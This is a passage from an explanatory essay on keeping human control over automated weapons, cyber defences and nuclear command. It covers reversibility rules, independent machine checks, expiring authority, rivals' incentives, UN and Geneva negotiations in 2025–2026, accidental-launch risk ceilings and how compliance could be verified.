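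Other evasions are harder to counter. A missile that the radar picks up only at 10 km arrives too soon for an officer to approve a shot, whatever the rules allow. And if the enemy sends 20 slow missiles together, an officer who needs five seconds for each can approve only 16 shots in 83 seconds. For that case, the ship needs a wider mode that engineers have already tested and the captain can switch on when the raid appears.

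Someone also has to decide in advance what the machine does in conditions nobody foresaw. A ship's system can alert an officer, but a drone without a radio must be programmed to turn back or land in an empty place. Otherwise, the machine will carry on with a plan that no longer fits the situation. The American plan Furtherance had the same fault.

An approval can limit the place, target type and duration and still be too broad, as with "any armed vehicle in this province for a month". One way to test an approval is to ask the officer who gives it to list what the weapon might hit by mistake. That list is short if the approval covers two hours in an area of open sea. For a month in a province, it would include vehicles belonging to friendly troops, police and guarded aid convoys, and the officer could not say where most of them would be.

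### Matching speed to reversibility

It is reasonable to let a machine act at once when somebody can undo a mistake, as with blocking network traffic or isolating a laptop, and to leave the decision to a person when nobody can undo the harm, as with bombing a building.

A hospital laboratory system that sends blood test results to the wards is a harder case, because reversing an action may not undo its effects. Suppose security software wrongly flags the system as taken over by an intruder and isolates it. An analyst can reconnect it with a few clicks, but a patient who gets the wrong treatment because a result came late may not recover.

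The rule therefore needs two times. Let T be how long people can manage without the system before anyone suffers lasting harm. Let R be how long it takes someone to notice the mistake, decide, and reconnect the system. The software can act alone if R is less than T. With invented but plausible values:

| System | T | R | Can software isolate it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop at reception | 1 day | 1 hour | Yes |
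| Laboratory results, by day | 1 hour | 15 minutes | Yes |
| Laboratory results, at night with no analyst on duty | 1 hour | 3 hours | No |
| Heart monitor during an operation | Under 1 minute | 15 minutes | No |

The laboratory system gets different answers by day and by night, although the machine and software are the same. The hospital can change the night answer by keeping an analyst on call, which shortens R, or by having staff phone urgent results to the wards, which lengthens T. It can also cut the system's internet connection but keep its connection to the wards so that results still get through, though an intruder already inside could still spread to the wards.

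Where the answer is no, the rule forbids automatic action, and the delay harms the hospital when the attack is real. An intruder who has three hours at night might encrypt the laboratory's records and put the laboratory out of action for weeks, which could harm more patients than a false alarm would. So the rule also shows where to spend money on an analyst or a backup.

The software should also have a cap on how many machines it can disconnect without a person's approval, such as 20 an hour. If reconnecting a machine takes an analyst five minutes, disconnecting one is a small nuisance, but reconnecting 5,000 would take one analyst more than 400 hours. A fast outbreak will exceed the cap, so someone must be available to raise it. Releasing software updates in stages limits damage in much the same way as a cap.

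Interceptors fit the rule less well, because destroying a drone can't be undone. They qualify when the worst likely mistake is destroying a machine with nobody in it and falling wreckage is unlikely to hurt anyone.

Some actions are easy to stop but hard to take back politically. For example, an army could jam an enemy's early-warning satellite for ten minutes without damaging anything. But during those ten minutes the enemy cannot tell whether missiles are coming, and may assume that they are. A person should therefore decide whether to jam the satellite, even though the jamming is technically reversible.

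### A second machine as the check

A computer may take a few thousandths of a second to do a check that takes a person a minute. Relays in substations already verify a message's authentication code before acting on it, and brokers' software tests each order before it reaches the stock market. A weapon or a network defence could likewise require confirmation from a second system before it acts.

How much this helps depends on the voting rule. Suppose each system mistakes 1 percent of harmless objects for attacks and 1 percent of attacks for harmless objects, and that their errors are independent.

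| Rule for acting | Harmless objects attacked | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| One system decides | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two systems can trigger | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Both of two systems must agree | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two of three systems must agree | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two systems, the always/never dilemma remains, because requiring both to agree makes wrongful attacks a hundred times rarer but nearly doubles the missed ones. Adding a third system reduces both errors, with little extra delay if all three work at the same time. This is the strongest argument for machine-speed checks, since few other measures reduce both errors within the time available to respond.

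The table's figure for the two-of-three rule assumes that the three systems make errors independently. If a tenth of each system's errors have a cause common to all three, the rule fails about 0.12 percent of the time, four times as often as in the table. If half of the errors are shared, it fails about 0.5 percent of the time, only half the error rate of a single system. Even different AI models may share many errors if they were trained on similar data, and an adversary who finds a trick that works on one will try it on the others.

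Engineers can reduce the overlap in the systems' mistakes by giving the second one different evidence. An infrared camera won't make a radar's mistakes. It also helps to have the second system check something different. If the first checks whether an object looks like a missile, the second can check whether any airliner should be there now. For a fixed target, it can compare the database entry with recent satellite images, which would have had a good chance of identifying the school in Minab.

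The checking system should only be able to refuse. A fault in it can then cause a missed attack, which may be serious, but cannot by itself start one. For a nuclear force, where a false launch is much worse than a delay, agreement between the two machines should not be enough to authorize a launch, because nobody can measure how many errors they share.

### Pauses and expiry

Commanders can also make delegated authority expire. The system stops after a set time or number of actions, and a person must renew its permission before it continues.

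In the escalation loop with g = 1.1, the two sides' systems could exchange 6,000 rounds in the ten minutes officers needed to react. If the systems stop at the 20th response and wait for a person, the last action is about 6.7 times as strong as the first. That could still be a serious clash, but the officers would get involved before the weapons ran out.

Unlike the traders of 2010, enemies have no exchange that can pause them all at once, but either side can break a loop of retaliation by pausing its own strikes. If the other side's system was only retaliating, it will then have nothing to respond to. In case the enemy is attacking on purpose, the side that pauses can keep its interceptors running and stop only its strikes on enemy territory.

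Expiry deals with the slower problem of approvals going out of date. Suppose that each day there is a 2 percent chance that something changes to make an approval wrong, such as families moving back to a village. After 30 days, the chance that it has gone wrong is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45 percent. If the approval lapses every evening, somebody has to look again. The British submarine letters also expire, but over a longer period, since officials destroy them unopened when a prime minister leaves office.

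If renewal only requires pressing the same button every two hours, an officer will eventually press it without thinking, as people do with approvals in general. A better renewal process would require information that the officer can get only by checking again, such as the list of flights due in the next two hours.

The adversary can also exploit expiry. An enemy who knows that a ship's automatic mode ends at noon may attack a minute later, so officers should renew it early and at irregular times. An enemy who cuts communications can stop a distant headquarters from renewing an automatic mode, so the captain on board should be able to renew the one that defends the ship. An attack drone's automatic mode should lapse when the link fails, because its commander can send another drone later.

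### What an agreement would change

A state can take any of these measures alone, but it may worry that a rival that takes none of them will be faster. An agreement can remove that worry if both sides keep the same check and each believes the other does.

The model of rivalry gives an idea of how much belief this takes. In its second version, a side gained 1 by getting ahead, lost 4 by falling behind and lost 2 through accidents if it dropped the check. Let t be the probability, in its view, that the rival keeps the check. Keeping its own check then yields −4(1 − t) on average, and dropping it yields −t − 2(1 − t). Keeping is better when

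−4(1 − t) > −t − 2(1 − t), or t > 2/3.

So a side doesn't need to be certain that the rival will comply, but it must think the rival probably will. Measures that give it more time to respond lower the probability required. If hardening or a secure second strike cuts the loss from falling behind from 4 to 2.5, t only has to exceed 1/3. If the loss is below 2, the side should keep its check even when it is sure that the rival won't comply.

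In the prisoner's dilemma version, where a = 3 and c = 1, trust does not help, because each side gains by dropping its check even if the rival keeps its own. So an agreement here needs penalties, like those in the SEC's rule for brokers.

### Pledges on nuclear use

The most widely accepted limit is that people should decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France, the United Kingdom and the United States included this principle in a joint document for the 2022 review of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In September 2024, about 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text that included it, as GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024) reported, but China did not. On 16 November 2024, the Chinese and American leaders met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." India told a UN committee in October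 2026 that it supports the same principle.

The Lima statement matters because it came from two rivals who agree on little else in this field. But it covers only the decision to use the weapons, not the warning systems, intelligence summaries and planning software that shape that decision. A president could order a launch because an AI system misread radar data and still comply with the statement.

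The UN General Assembly went further in a non-binding resolution, drafted under Mexico's lead and adopted on 1 December 2025. The resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole. It also urges nuclear states to publish policies confirming that such systems will not "autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use.

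The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against. Three of these countries had promised human control in 2022.

Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) attributes the nuclear states' opposition to a wish to avoid commitments that could restrict them later. The wording may also have contributed, since requiring human oversight of entire command systems could affect sensors and communications that already run automatically. Some governments without nuclear weapons also had doubts. In the Assembly's disarmament committee, Switzerland voted for the text but found it vague on what human control means for nuclear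 weapons, and thought it could have said more about how AI might reduce the risk of war. Japan abstained because it wanted a better balance between risks and opportunities. Both explanations are in the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025).

Klare (2025) notes in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States supported a broader resolution on military AI in 2024 but opposed a similar one a year later, warning of "a global governance regime" for the technology. Domestically, Congress has kept a policy statement that AI should not compromise the need for positive human action in carrying out a president's nuclear decisions.

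Other forums have done little to involve the nuclear states. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 2026 review conference ended in May without consensus, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution*. In December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons called on nuclear states to ensure human control, but all nine boycotted the meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

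### A ceiling on the risk of accidental launch

*Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) argues that promises of human control create a false sense of security, because a person in the loop can still act on bad information. It proposes that nuclear states instead agree to keep the risk of an accidental launch below a set number, for example 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

The idea comes from the regulation of nuclear power. American regulators used to prescribe particular safety features. By 1986 they had also set a target of less than one large release of radioactive material per million years of a reactor's operation. A skydiving regulator using this approach would require the parachute to open above 5,000 feet, but wouldn't specify whether to use a ripcord or an automatic device. Saltini and Pan think this approach suits AI because technology changes faster than a list of required features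 can.

To find out whether a system meets the ceiling, analysts draw an event tree. It starts from a failure and follows each safeguard that might stop it. Here is one with invented numbers:

1. A warning system reports an attack that isn't happening once in 10 years: 0.1 a year.
2. An automatic comparison with other sensors misses the error 1 time in 100.
3. Operators who look at the original data miss it 1 time in 10.
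4. The president orders a launch on the uncorrected warning 1 time in 100.

The product is 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.000001, or one accidental launch in a million years. That is ten times the proposed ceiling, and a full analysis would also add the results for every other kind of failure. If the operators followed the machine about 65 percent of the time, as the students in the flight simulator did, the risk would be 6.5 times as high, even with the same people in the loop.

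Nobody knows these numbers. About 80 years have passed without an accidental nuclear launch, and by a standard statistical rule this shows, with 95 percent confidence, only that the average risk was below 3/80, or nearly 4 percent a year. That bound is about 375,000 times the ceiling. Any claim that the risk is lower has to rest on the analysts' model, which is only as good as their assumptions about independence. An enemy who deliberately feeds false data into the warning system doesn't follow a failure rate.

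Saltini and Pan concede that the method is poor at accounting for human and organisational failings, and that countries may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence or may find that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile, because it would show how little the existing pledges guarantee.

A ceiling could also weaken human control if it replaced the pledge. A government could produce a calculation in which an automatic system meets the target and a tired officer doesn't, and no outsider could check it. The event tree seems more useful than the ceiling itself. It makes planners write down each safeguard and what it shares with the others, and rivals could compare methods without revealing their systems. The pledge would have to stay in force alongside it.

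### The Geneva conference of November 2026

The main negotiations on other weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members that restricts mines and blinding lasers. Its members spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, so the obvious deadline was the review conference held in Geneva that November.

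Seven countries (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. About 100 countries supported such rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The convention works by consensus, so one objection can stop a proposal.

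Early on 21 November the conference settled for a compromise. A group of government experts will work through 2027 and 2028 on an instrument about how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, and will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the mandate. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* quotes a version in which states will "elaborate" a possible accord.

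Supporters of a treaty want more than human involvement. The International Committee of the Red Cross asks states to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the committee reasons that an operator may not know which target such a weapon will strike, or when and where, which makes it hard to obey the rules that protect civilians. A ban limited to weapons that target people would not cover the Phalanx, because it shoots at missiles.

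The opponents' reasons have changed little. At the previous review conference, in 2021, the American delegation preferred a non-binding text, saying it would help clarify what existing law requires and promote responsible behaviour. Russia traditionally refuses to commit itself in advance. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reports both positions and also points to the two countries' large arms industries. The American argument has some force, because states that disagree about what the law already forbids will also read a new treaty differently. But it doesn't explain why the clarified rules should stay voluntary.

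Britain stands between the two sides. It used to hold that existing law was enough, but it has now joined the consensus on preparing an instrument that could become binding. UA.News' *Britain backs UN document on autonomous weapons development* reports that Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament autonomous weapons can reduce the risk to soldiers and operate where an enemy blocks access. He also said people must remain responsible for the use of force.

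Campaigners called the mandate watered down. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible. The experts' recommendation is not due until 2028, and two years is a long time when Russia's Molniyas went from discovery to a fatal strike in a city within a week in July 2026.

The supporters could get around the consensus rule by going through the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. In October 2026, 163 states in its disarmament committee backed a resolution that called for negotiations. Opponents of anti-personnel mines took a similar route in the 1990s, when willing states wrote their own treaty and put pressure on the others. The treaty greatly reduced the use of mines, but Russia and the United States never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave, citing the threat from Russia.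 A treaty without the most feared rival leaves that rival's advantage in place, and its members may leave when they feel threatened.

### Checking that a rival complies

Human decisions are harder for inspectors to count than missiles and silos. If a software change is enough to remove a drone's confirmation step, a state can show inspectors a compliant drone and load different code after they leave. Saltini and Pan see no simple way to verify nuclear pledges either.

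A drone without an antenna, like the Molniya in Zaporizhzhia, cannot receive an order to stop, and anyone who examines the wreckage can see that the antenna is missing. An agreement could therefore require every attack drone to carry a working receiver. A state could comply and still have nobody at the controls, because the receiver would prove only that a person could have intervened.

Records could fill part of that gap. Suppose each weapon's control station logs who approved a strike, when, and how long they looked at the evidence. Every day the army publishes a short code computed from the log. The code reveals nothing about the log's contents, but it would no longer match if anyone altered the log later. After a disputed strike, investigators could ask for the entry and check it against the code. A state could still write false entries from the start or refuse to hand over the entries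 investigators ask for. But inventing thousands of believable approvals every day that match flight times and the wreckage an enemy collects is more work than issuing a denial.

Limits that delay a missile launch are easier to verify than limits on software. Inspectors can see whether warheads are in storage or on missiles, and putting stored warheads back on missiles takes hours of visible activity. Two rivals who cannot trust each other's code could begin with such limits, since a force that needs an hour to launch cannot fire within five minutes of a warning, whether a person or an AI system makes the decision.
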